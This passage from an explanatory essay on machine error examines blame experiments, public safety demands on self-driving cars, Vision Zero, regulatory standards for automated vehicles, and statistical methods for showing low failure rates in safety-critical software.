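In the last two rows, participants blamed an AI that chose criminal means to an innocent goal about as much as one that sought power for itself, though the difference matters a great deal to researchers trying to correct an agent's aims. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking, participants saw the human as the greater cause. When the story also included the developer, participants saw the user as less of a cause, but not the AI.

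Blaming a machine can cost a victim money. After their mock jurors had divided the fault once, Nguyen and colleagues told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how one counts, the juror moved at least part of the AI's share to the user or the victim. If a victim loses $100,000 and a jury moves 1% of the fault to her, she can still recover $99,000 under a rule that deducts her share, but nothing under the stricter rule of contributory negligence.

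### How safe people want driverless cars to be

In *How safe is safe enough*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 873 Americans how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would accept one that avoided 10% of the accidents average drivers have. Yet the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated that introducing cars that safe would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting for nearly perfect ones.

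Shariff and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that people overrate their own driving. The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and people who rated themselves more highly demanded more safety from the car. Respondents could not rate themselves worse than average on that scale, so in a second survey 896 people ranked themselves against other drivers instead. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers. The second explanation is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it is as good as a person. At most levels of safety, fewer people would ride in a self-driving car than with an equally safe human driver.

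A third study, with 1,925 participants, casts doubt on the first explanation. Shariff and colleagues told half of them that most people overrate themselves. On average, these participants ranked their own driving at the 61st percentile, compared with the 73rd among the others. They also demanded less of human drivers, but not significantly less of self-driving cars. Overconfidence is therefore correlated with strict demands on self-driving cars but probably does little to cause them. The remaining explanation, algorithm aversion, describes the gap between people's demands on humans and on machines but doesn't really explain it.

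A sense of betrayal may be part of the explanation. Shariff and colleagues cite experiments in which people awarded higher damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. People also preferred a vaccine that fails 2% of the time to one that fails 1% of the time but has a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Someone who cared only about outcomes would normally choose the second vaccine. If people see a self-driving car as a safety device, they may react to its errors the same way.

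Even so, people did not demand zero error. In the third study, they wanted, on average, a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. A car that met the 79% standard could still crash, since even very safe drivers sometimes do.

### Should public judgments count?

None of these experiments can show that a machine deserves blame. Hidalgo and colleagues say they describe how people judge machines, not how people should. Stuart and Kneer suspect that people make a mistake when they see a robot pursuing a goal, infer that it has a mind, and then treat it as something that can be guilty. Even if ordinary speakers determine what "blame" means, they can still be wrong about the thing they apply it to. Someone who blames the robot Jarvis on the grounds that it knew the risk is using the word correctly, but is mistaken if Jarvis knew nothing.

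Public opinion has a better claim to influence safety requirements, because the public will bear the risk. It also matters in practice, because approving a car that hardly anyone will use won't save many lives. If 11% of driving moved to cars that have 10% fewer accidents, total accidents would fall by only about 1%.

Regulators shouldn't simply adopt the number that people give in a survey. If a demand rests on a false belief, such as most respondents' belief that they are among the safest quarter of drivers, it should lose its weight once the belief is corrected. But people who fully understand the statistics can still object to being harmed by a device meant to protect them. That objection deserves some weight even against a lower death toll, though how much depends on when it is acceptable to impose a risk on other people. The surveys also leave out those other people, such as pedestrians,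 who can't refuse to encounter the car. Shariff and colleagues asked about accepting a ride, which anyone can refuse.

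## Is it wrong to deploy a machine that will sometimes err?

A pedestrian who never agreed to share the street with driverless cars can object to their release even if their makers were careful and honest. The strictest version of this objection would keep such machines off the street until their errors hurt no one. The best-known attempt to make zero a moral standard comes from road-safety policy, though it was designed with human drivers in mind.

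### Vision Zero

In October 1997 the Swedish parliament passed a road safety bill based on Vision Zero, the aim that eventually nobody will die or suffer serious injury in road traffic. The principle behind it, as Tingvall and Haworth (1999) state in *Vision Zero*, is that it "can never be ethically acceptable that people are killed or seriously injured" on the roads. Governments had usually weighed deaths against travel time and money. Under Vision Zero, they may not exchange life and health for other benefits, so how fast people may travel depends on how safe the roads and vehicles are.

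Vision Zero aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries, not errors. Tingvall and Haworth assume that people will keep making mistakes and cars will keep colliding, so they want designers to keep the force of every foreseeable collision below the level that causes lasting harm. Under this approach, well-designed cars should go no faster than about 30 km/h where they mix with pedestrians, 50 km/h where they can hit each other from the side, and 70 km/h where they can collide head-on. Roundabouts are safer than traffic lights by this standard, because although they tend to have more crashes, the cars are moving more slowly and fewer people die.

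Vision Zero also makes the designers of the road system ultimately responsible for its safety. If road users break the rules because they don't know them or can't follow them, the designers have to take further steps. For an autonomous machine, this means designing it to limit the harm from the errors that will remain. A light delivery robot that moves at walking pace can misjudge many pedestrians without seriously injuring any. Vision Zero therefore supports the idea that nobody should accept a death in exchange for a faster trip, but it gives little support to the broader idea that every machine error is wrong.

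### Is it rational to aim for zero?

Critics call the goal unattainable. The Swedish road research institute VTI interviewed 20 local politicians responsible for road safety for a study published in 2005, and most thought Vision Zero important but unrealistic. Some added that an impossible vision is pointless. Psychologists have found that harder goals generally make people try harder, but that people give up when the gap between the goal and what they achieve gets too wide.

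Philosophers who defend Vision Zero reply that a goal that can't be fully achieved can still be rational if people can get closer to it. Political movements have made progress by aiming for complete equality or freedom, though nobody expects to achieve either. Some goals would also lose their moral point if people lowered them to what is realistic. A government that aimed only to keep the number of slaves low would have misunderstood what is wrong with slavery. To keep such a goal from discouraging people, its defenders recommend interim targets with dates. Sweden, for example, aimed for no more than 220 road deaths in 2020, and it had 223 in 2019.

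This reply seems right about goals, but a goal can still do damage if managers turn it into a score. Sidney Dekker, who studies safety at work, warns that a target of zero accidents tempts companies to hide them, particularly when bonuses depend on the number reported. An engineering team that has promised zero errors is likewise tempted to call an error something else.

Cost is a more serious objection. The Norwegian road-safety researcher Rune Elvik argued in 1999 that eliminating traffic deaths could take so much money from fighting other causes of death that more people would die overall. Part of his argument converted lost income into a number of deaths, on the grounds that people in richer societies live longer. Vision Zero's defenders answer that this conversion is unreliable, because longevity also depends on how equally a society shares its income, and money spent on safety is income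 for somebody. That is a good answer to the calculation, but a government still can't spend the same money on both crash barriers and ambulances.

Defenders of Vision Zero also answer by distinguishing two ways of handling a conflict between goals. Economic policymakers usually compromise first and then set a goal, such as a level of unemployment compatible with low inflation. Police forces first set the goal of no manslaughter at all, then treat any shortfall as a failure they must tolerate for now. Vision Zero moves road safety from the first approach to the second. The Swedish Transport Administration's *This is Vision Zero* similarly notes that people already take it for granted that nobody should die in accidents at work, on trains or in aircraft. On this view, Sweden still trades safety for mobility, but regrets doing so. If zero deaths had been a condition for using the roads, Sweden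 would have had to close them in 1997. Zero can therefore be the right goal for a machine's makers without being a condition for deploying the machine.

Some critics also call Vision Zero paternalistic, since drivers accept the risks of driving. This objection is weak for human drivers. A device that stops a drunk person from starting a car mainly protects other people, and limiting what someone may do to others isn't paternalism. The objection is weaker still for autonomous machines, because they can harm people who never accepted the risk, such as a child who runs into the path of a driverless car.

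### What "ought implies can" rules out

If nobody can reach zero, it may seem that nobody can have a duty to reach it. The argument relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which came up earlier in connection with Oedipus:

1. Nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do.
2. Nobody can build a machine that acts in open surroundings and never errs.
3. So nobody has a duty to build one.

The conclusion follows, and step 2 is plausible for a car or a robot that learns, though perhaps not for a very simple device. But the conclusion is about building machines, not releasing them. A company can always prevent its robot's errors by leaving the robot in the warehouse. Everyone can obey the rule "Never release a machine that will err", so "ought implies can" gives no reason to reject it. Anyone who thinks deployment is permissible has to show that withholding the machine would be worse,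 or at least that people may impose the risk.

Under this principle, engineers also still have a duty to reduce errors. Suppose they find 50 faults a year in a robot's software and can repair any of them within a week, but new ones keep turning up. The software will never be free of faults, yet the engineers may be able to repair each one. Being unable to fix everything therefore doesn't excuse leaving a known fault alone. One of the ethical rules that Tingvall and Haworth report fits this duty. It requires designers to take the steps needed to avoid a similar event whenever someone dies or is seriously injured. They can do that after every crash, even though someone else will later die in a different way.

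Tingvall and Haworth point out that a country can always cut serious road injuries to almost nothing by lowering speeds far enough. People who say that zero is impossible usually mean that reaching it would require giving up too much. They then need to explain what would be lost by reaching zero and what would be lost by falling short of it.

### The lives that waiting would cost

The main argument for deploying fallible machines is comparative. People err too, so if a machine errs less than the people it replaces, keeping it off the road until it is perfect will cost lives. Suppose that 1,000 people a year die on a country's roads. A driverless car is ready that would reduce this to 800 if it replaced every human driver, and ten more years of development would reduce it to 100. Over 30 years, the deaths under different policies would be:

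| Policy | Years 1–10 | Years 11–30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait ten years, then switch to the better car | 10,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Switch now and improve the car on the same schedule | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Switch now and never improve the car | 8,000 | 16,000 | 24,000 |
| Switch now to a worse car that kills 1,200 a year for three years, then 100 | 4,300 | 2,000 | 6,300 |

If the makers keep improving the car, waiting leads to 2,000 more deaths than releasing it early. If they stop improving it once they have permission to sell it, early release leads to 12,000 more deaths than waiting. The argument for early release therefore depends on the makers' duty to keep reducing errors, and on somebody enforcing that duty.

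Anyone who counts only total deaths would have to prefer the worse car, even though 600 more people would die in the first three years than if people had gone on driving. Its makers would learn so quickly from its crashes that it would have the lowest total. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, think the industry comes close to this reasoning when it resists regulation in the name of future lives saved. People would die early on for the sake of a benefit to others that may never arrive. That is a good reason to require a car to be at least as safe as human drivers on the day of its release, whatever its makers promise for later.

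Driverless cars must also be compared with the right alternative, which is people driving equally well-equipped cars. Koopman and Widen imagine a driverless fleet that has 10% fewer deaths than ordinary traffic, entirely because of automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Suppose that 1,000 people die in ordinary traffic, 900 would die with the driverless cars, and only 700 would die if people drove the same new cars. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise 100 lives saved, although 200 more people would die than if people drove those cars. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite data in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than off, even though their cars did much better than the national fleet.

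Even a correct comparison may not settle how much safer a machine should be. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Machine Performance and Human Failure*, the law professor Horst Eidenmüller writes that if the only aim is to reduce the cost of accidents, a country should admit driverless cars as soon as they are slightly safer than people, and then ban human drivers. He rejects this reasoning, partly because it leaves out things like the pleasure of driving and partly because people have rights that don't depend on such calculations. He argues that we can reasonably demand much more of machines than of people because we choose whether to admit machines, while we have to live among other people.

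We can't avoid living among people, but letting them drive is a choice too. The state licenses human drivers, including teenagers, who crash far more often than their parents. Because admitting machines is a choice, somebody must justify it, but that doesn't mean the machine must be ten times safer than the driver it replaces, when people are also harmed during the extra years of waiting.

### Who bears the new risk

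After the switch, 800 people die each year instead of 1,000, but some of those 800 would have lived if people had gone on driving. In Koopman and Widen's most extreme example, driverless cars halve the number of road deaths, but everyone they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. Few people would accept that, however many lives it saved overall.

A less extreme case is harder. Suppose that the 1,000 deaths under human driving are 700 people in cars and 300 pedestrians, and that the switch changes this to 400 and 400. Total deaths fall by 200, but 100 more pedestrians die. Someone who rides and walks in average amounts is safer overall and has little to complain about, but someone who never rides in a car gets only the extra danger. A European Commission report on the ethics of driverless vehicles, which Koopman and Widen cite, recommends that no category of road user should face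 more risk than before. This seems a sound rule where designers can meet it without giving up too much, for example by making the cars slow down near people on foot, though passengers would then save less time. If there really were no way to meet it, refusing the switch would mean 300 more deaths in cars each year to prevent 100 on foot, and it is much less clear that this would be right.

Lack of consent matters most in the same cases. Pedestrians never consented to driverless cars or to human drivers. If the switch to driverless cars lowers a pedestrian's own risk, she has little reason to object on grounds of safety, though she may still want a say in it. If it raises her risk for someone else's convenience, her lack of consent is a serious objection, even if the country's roads become safer on average. The wheelchair user who finds a delivery robot blocking the curb ramp is in this position,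 because the ramp was clear before the robots were introduced.

Human drivers make their mistakes separately, but every car in a fleet that runs the same software can make the same mistake on the same day. Koopman and Widen mention defective updates, overloaded phone networks and power cuts that put out the traffic lights as possible causes. Suppose a fleet causes no deaths in a normal year but has a one-in-ten chance each year of a bad update that kills 8,000 people. The average is 800 deaths a year, as before. But the fleet has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of going five years without a death, and regulators would probably take that record as proof of safety.

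So the average number of deaths is not enough to judge a fleet by. Manufacturers can limit this danger by sending each update to a small part of the fleet first. If 1% of the cars get the bad update and the company stops there, about 80 people die instead of 8,000. It is wrong for a company to update all its cars at once when it could do so in stages, even if the update turns out to be harmless, because doing so exposes people to a risk that the company could easily have avoided.

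Deploying a machine is therefore not wrong just because it will sometimes err. Deployment can be wrong because the machine is more dangerous than the realistic alternative, because its risks fall on people who get nothing in return, or because its makers left out a precaution they could reasonably have taken.

### Acceptable misalignment

The comparative argument works best where there is a long record of people doing the same job. A household robot that keeps learning for years may eventually do things no person did before. For such robots, van Lier and colleagues want to replace the goal of matching human values as closely as possible with a test of when the remaining mismatch is acceptable.

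They think a complete match is impossible, whichever way engineers attempt it. Engineers could try to build a robot that is a moral agent, but that might require something like consciousness, which nobody knows how to create, and the robot might still adopt values different from ours. Or engineers could give the robot a set of values to follow. Somebody then has to choose the values, and not everyone can take part. A short list leaves a lot open to interpretation, while a long one is likely to contain conflicts. People's values also change over time, and engineers may be unable to convey all the background assumptions and exceptions that people take for granted.

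These difficulties make a complete match very unlikely for a general-purpose robot. They don't show that every robot will do something unacceptable, because a machine that only sorts parcels may never meet a situation in which people's values conflict. But van Lier and colleagues have another reason for changing the goal, which doesn't depend on a complete match being impossible. Even a robot that matches our values very closely could learn one behaviour that we find intolerable.

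Van Lier and colleagues use a playground as their model. Children will fall whatever the designer does, so the designer keeps the climbing frames low and the ground soft. The researchers consider the remaining risk acceptable only if it meets three conditions.

It must be **limited**, with credible bounds on the harm the robot can do. Probability and severity both matter, as do the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, whether the damage can be undone, and whether many small risks could add up to a large one. Frequent failures may be tolerable if they are easy to repair, but low probability alone doesn't make the risk of a catastrophe acceptable.

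Deploying a machine that will sometimes err must be justified to the public. Assessors have to consider who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or compensation. Popularity isn't enough to justify deployment, since people may accept a technology only because they lack information or alternatives.

The judgment must also remain open to revision. For example, rising temperatures have made some playground equipment that was once safe hot enough to burn children.

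The robot with the bad waiting rule shows why a low risk isn't enough. The company might argue that the risk is limited, since the robot is slow and light and rarely meets a wheelchair user. But that risk would be much harder to justify, because it falls almost entirely on disabled people who didn't order anything. If the company gives them no way to report a blocked ramp, the judgment isn't really modifiable either.

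Van Lier and colleagues would introduce robots in four stages, as a social experiment that people can stop:

1. **System alignment.** Developers test the robot, document what they don't know about it, and make its appearance match its abilities. They might remove eyes that cannot see, for instance, because people will assume that the robot has noticed them.
2. **Context alignment.** Experts and people affected by the robot decide whether it suits a particular place and job. They can send it back for more work or refuse it.
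3. **Normative alignment.** An organisation such as a museum or hospital uses the robot under supervision, giving it more freedom step by step. The aim is a list of behaviours that the robot may learn.
4. **Individual alignment.** People may use the robot at home within those limits. Van Lier and colleagues compare this with keeping pets, where some animals require a licence and an agency can take away a dangerous one.

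The proposal gives assessors good questions but no thresholds, so two panels could agree on every fact about a robot and still disagree about whether its risk is limited. Van Lier and colleagues also leave open who would oversee the stages. They say acceptable incidents should have minimal consequences for society, which suits a robot that might break a vase, but no one would call the consequences of a road death minimal. Read strictly, the test could exclude a driverless car that saves 200 lives a year. The panel may consider how valuable the robot's job is, but the three conditions would be clearer if they included a comparison with what happens when people do that job.

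### How safe the rules require a machine to be

Regulators face the same problem, and none of the main standards they use requires zero error. The standards differ in what they compare the machine with, so the same car can pass some and fail others.

In Britain, employers have to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), this has meant that they may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In 2017, a German government ethics commission introduced a standard for driverless cars called positive risk balance. As Koopman and Widen explain, this standard allows a country to license the cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human driving, and it accepts the unavoidable risk that remains. Koopman and Widen regard it as necessary but not sufficient, for the reasons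 given above about fairness and repeated faults.

Freedom from unreasonable risk is the vaguest of these standards. The European Union requires it of fully automated vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *Unreasonable risk* (2025) defines unreasonable risk as risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations, which makes the standard almost the same as positive risk balance. The paper also gives a wider definition, risk that is unacceptable according to society's moral concepts. Under that definition, a car could be safer than human drivers and still fail the standard.

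The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and their providers to declare that level. Providers must also judge the residual risk acceptable, though van Lier and colleagues point out that the Act does not fully settle how they should decide. The Act leaves cars mostly to vehicle law, but it covers many other machines, such as some medical devices.

The invented car that reduces deaths from 1,000 to 800 a year shows how far the standards differ. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so suppose that only 500 people a year would die if every driver were careful and competent. The car would then be safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful and competent one. Suppose also that an extra sensor, at 100 euros per car, would reduce the car's 800 deaths to 700. With ten million cars that each last ten years, the sensor would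 cost a million euros per life saved, which is hardly disproportionate.

| Standard | Verdict on the car |
|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable | Fails until it has the sensor |
| Positive risk balance | Passes |
| As safe as a careful and competent driver | Fails, even with the sensor |
| Free from unreasonable risk | Passes if the comparison is with average drivers |
| "Appropriate" accuracy | No verdict until someone decides what is appropriate |

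The new United Nations rules on automated driving combine two of these standards. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the draft's central principle was that a system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the rules in June 2026. The rules take two legal forms. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which takes effect in a country only through that country's own law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that it was established on 24 June with the votes of China, the EU and the United States, among others. The other, draft Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December. A United Nations notice (2026) dated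 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

The draft doesn't require manufacturers to prove that their cars will never cause a crash. They have to present a safety case showing that any residual risk is below the level of unreasonable risk, and the draft attaches no number to that level. It does say that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", but *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, also quotes a requirement that the system try to reduce the severity of collisions it cannot avoid. An earlier regulation, from 2021, came closer to requiring zero collisions, but only in certain motorway situations. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the regulation used models of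 drivers to identify which situations are preventable, and that it expects the system to avoid an accident in those.

Manufacturers will also have some freedom to decide what counts as a competent and careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that treats this driver as a general concept. Manufacturers could compare their cars with data on real drivers or with a description of good driving behaviour, and no approach is considered better in advance. This flexibility is useful because countries and roads differ, but two companies could meet the same standard with cars that differ considerably in safety.

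The UK has considered requiring driverless cars to be safer than a careful and competent driver, the minimum set by the Automated Vehicles Act. *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a Department for Transport consultation on the principles for authorising the cars, proposes to keep that minimum and calls it "unrealistic to expect" zero collisions. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the minimum too low for machines that never get tired or drunk. The department replies that nobody has defined a higher standard and that adding one to the international rules would delay the cars and their safety benefits. This is the comparative argument again, and it again fails if manufacturers stop improving their cars once they are on the road. British law partly guards against that by requiring the transport secretary to assess the performance of the driverless fleet every year.

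## How low an error rate can testing and experience show?

Most legal standards for driverless cars compare a car's errors with those of human drivers, so someone has to measure how often the car errs. The obvious way is to drive it and count the errors, which works well for common ones such as scraped bumpers. But deaths are so rare, even among human drivers, that a company may have to drive for years before the count gives a reliable estimate of the death rate, and no length of time without an error shows that the rate is zero.

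### The rule of three

Suppose a machine has the same chance p of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, engineers can ask how large p would have to be for such a clean run to have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. A thousand trials without a failure therefore support a claim of at most 3 failures per thousand, with 95% confidence, and a million support a claim of at most 3 per million. The bound 3/n shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero.

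For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) applies this to a nuclear reactor's protection system, which has to act only when something goes wrong. Engineers rate such a system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed. Showing that this probability is no higher than 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and showing that it is no higher than 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000.

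*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a machine worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that this machine is better than the bound also depends on how good it was likely to be before anyone tested it, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the rule to driverless cars. Crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, their makers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If one person died during the test, the 3 in the formula would become about 4.7, and the required distance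 would rise to about 435 million miles.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. But a clean record sets only an upper limit on the rate. To measure a death rate like the human one to within 20%, researchers would have to wait for about 96 deaths. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Measuring a safer car's death rate would take even longer because there would be fewer deaths.

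The calculation assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, quotes Lorenzo Strigini, one of Zhao's co-authors, on this point. Strigini accepts the RAND conclusion when the only evidence is how far the car has driven without an accident.

The trials must also resemble real use. Before the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England opened, testers ran its protection software through a great many cases, but these weren't a representative sample of the demands the software would face in a reactor, so assessors couldn't turn the results directly into a failure probability. They considered the results alongside other evidence and, according to Littlewood, settled on 1 in 1,000. The original requirement had been 1 in 10,000, but a reassessment of the whole plant's safety found that 1 in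 1,000 was enough.

### One failure in a billion missions

Aircraft need much more reliable software than that. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is 10 hours divided by 10⁻⁹, which is 10 billion hours. Testers who want to see even one failure should expect to wait this long:

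| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Observing one failure would give a very poor estimate of the failure rate, and Butler and Finelli say that such systems usually cost too much for testers to run more than ten copies. Sifakis asks for a less strict rate of about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour in critical autonomous systems. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate takes 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34 years with a thousand copies running at once. He adds that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee such a rate.

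Some systems that rarely receive inputs are easier to test. If a machine receives one input a day in use and testers can feed it ten a second, they can cover the 10 billion hours in about 16 months. A flight-control computer already handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers have little room to go faster. Somebody also has to decide whether each answer was right, which can take longer than computing the answer.

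### Why fixing bugs doesn't shorten the test

Engineers normally test a program until it fails, repair the fault and test again, rather than running a finished program and waiting to see whether it fails. Failures become rarer as they do this, and they may be tempted to assume that the trend will continue until it reaches the required rate.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. A program known as A1 failed on 98% of its inputs with one bug removed and on 0.08% with six removed. On the line they fitted to these figures, each further repair divides the failure rate by about four. A ten-hour mission at ten inputs a second has 360,000 inputs, so the program may fail on no more than about 3 in 10¹⁵ of them. The line reaches that level after 23 repairs, but a bug has to be found before it can be repaired, and the 23rd would appear about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, which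 would take 340,000 years at ten a second. For the other five programs in the experiment, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

Littlewood describes the same slowdown in a military-style command and control system. Its estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing, and 1,054 seconds after 74,364 seconds of testing. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. Frequent faults tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In a study of large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only once in about 5,000 years of running. Removing one such fault hardly changes the failure rate, but a program can contain many of them.

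A repair can also introduce a new fault of any severity. Littlewood therefore recommends treating critical software as a new program after every repair and counting only the failure-free operation since then. This is strict, because most of the code hasn't changed. Zhao and colleagues' method lets assessors keep some of the old evidence if they can justify a belief about how the new failure rate relates to the old one. Without that justification, a long record from before the repair may not apply to the repaired program.

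### Possible perfection

A run without failures never proves that the failure rate is zero, because some very small rate would explain it almost as well. The closest anyone has come to a measurable claim of zero error is to estimate the probability that the rate is exactly zero. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, call software perfect if it "will never fail in a specific operating environment". Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, so the claim always comes with a probability. Zhao and colleagues make this claim only for systems so simple that perfection is believable, such as a program that does little more than shut down a reactor when a reading passes a limit.

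A 90% probability of perfection is very different from a 90% success rate. A machine with a 90% success rate will almost certainly fail within a hundred uses. If a machine is 90% likely to be perfect, there is at least a 90% chance that it never fails at all. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, put this in a formula. Let p be the probability that the software has no relevant fault, and q the chance that it fails on any one demand if it does have one. Then

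P(no failure in n demands) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but p stays the same. This matters in aviation, where regulators want no catastrophic failure in the whole life of an aircraft type. By 2014 the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights. A program known only to have a failure rate of one in a million flights would have had practically no chance of completing them all without failure, while one with p = 0.99 would have had at least a 99% chance.

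Rushby and colleagues think this explains what certifiers get from their long checks of requirements and code. The checks provide confidence that the software has no faults. The strictest level of the aviation software standard has 71 objectives, yet nobody expects the checks to uncover faults at that late stage.

Clean running then adds to that confidence through Bayes' theorem. After n clean demands, the probability of perfection is

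p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ)

Suppose an assessor starts out 90% sure that a system is perfect, and believes that it fails once in 10,000 demands if it isn't. An imperfect system would get through 10,000 demands about 37% of the time, so after a clean run the probability of perfection is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37), or about 0.96. If the hidden failure chance is 1 in 100 million, an imperfect system would almost always pass as well, and the test tells the assessor next to nothing:

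| Failure chance per demand, if imperfect | Belief in perfection after 10,000 clean demands | After 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.961 | nearly 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.901 | 0.961 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.90001 | 0.901 |

Assessors never know the failure chance q, and a cautious one has to consider small values. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds the most pessimistic answer for failure-free tests by placing q at the bottom of each range the assessor allows. If the bottom of the lowest range is practically zero, and all the assessor's doubt could fall in that range, failure-free tests barely change the assessor's belief. So the assessor needs some reason to think that an imperfect system would fail often enough for testers to notice.

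A tiny q matters little for predicting the near future, though, because a fault that almost never shows up will probably not show up next year either. The faults that matter most are rare enough to have escaped the test but common enough to appear soon afterwards. If p = 0.9 and the system has handled n demands without failure, the worst case is a q of about 0.7/n. Even then, the system has at least a 97% chance of handling another n demands without failure. By comparison, Littlewood gives software that someone has no prior reason to trust only an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has.

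Rushby and colleagues use this to explain how an aircraft can enter service after perhaps a thousand test flights. Those flights can justify a forecast for the first six months with a small fleet, though not for the whole life of the type. If nothing fails in that time, the six months become evidence for the next, larger step. The reasoning works, but it means that some of the evidence comes from flights carrying the early passengers.

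Allowing for the possibility that a system is perfect also helps when tests may not be independent. A tester who repeats nearly the same case 10,000 times learns little more than from running it once. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that an assessor who suspects such repetition can eventually lose confidence as a run without failures grows, because repetitive tests would explain a very long run better than a good but imperfect system would. If the assessor thinks the system might be perfect, perfection could also explain the run, and further successes cannot lower confidence in a bound on the system's failure rate.

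The weak point is the initial 0.9. In their work on driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that assessors ask what fraction of similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out after long use to have no safety faults. That is the right question, but Littlewood found surprisingly little data on the reliability of products from any particular development process. Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers for their estimates, which is easier but reveals more about the certifiers' beliefs than about the software. A single critical failure also reduces the probability of perfection to zero. The claim covers only the failures that the assessor has chosen to count.

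Nobody can sensibly claim that a whole driverless car is perfect, because a tyre can burst on a highway however good the software is. Zhao and colleagues therefore assume that the car's death rate can't fall below some minimum, for example 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. They are more hopeful about a simple safety subsystem that only brings the car to a stop, since it might be perfect even if the software it guards isn't.

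### Driverless cars after 271 million miles

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with those of people driving in the same cities:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
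| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Over that distance, average human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo's cars had about 3, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

The comparison could still be unfair. Waymo has to report even slight contacts to the regulator, while the human figures come from police reports, which miss many crashes. Waymo corrects the human injury figures for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, but it doesn't correct the figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries, where missing reports would make human drivers look safer than they are. It gives more weight to human crashes in the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, but it cannot adjust for the time of day, and its cities have hardly any snow. Waymo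 chose these methods itself, but it has published them in peer-reviewed journals and released the underlying data, so other researchers can check them.

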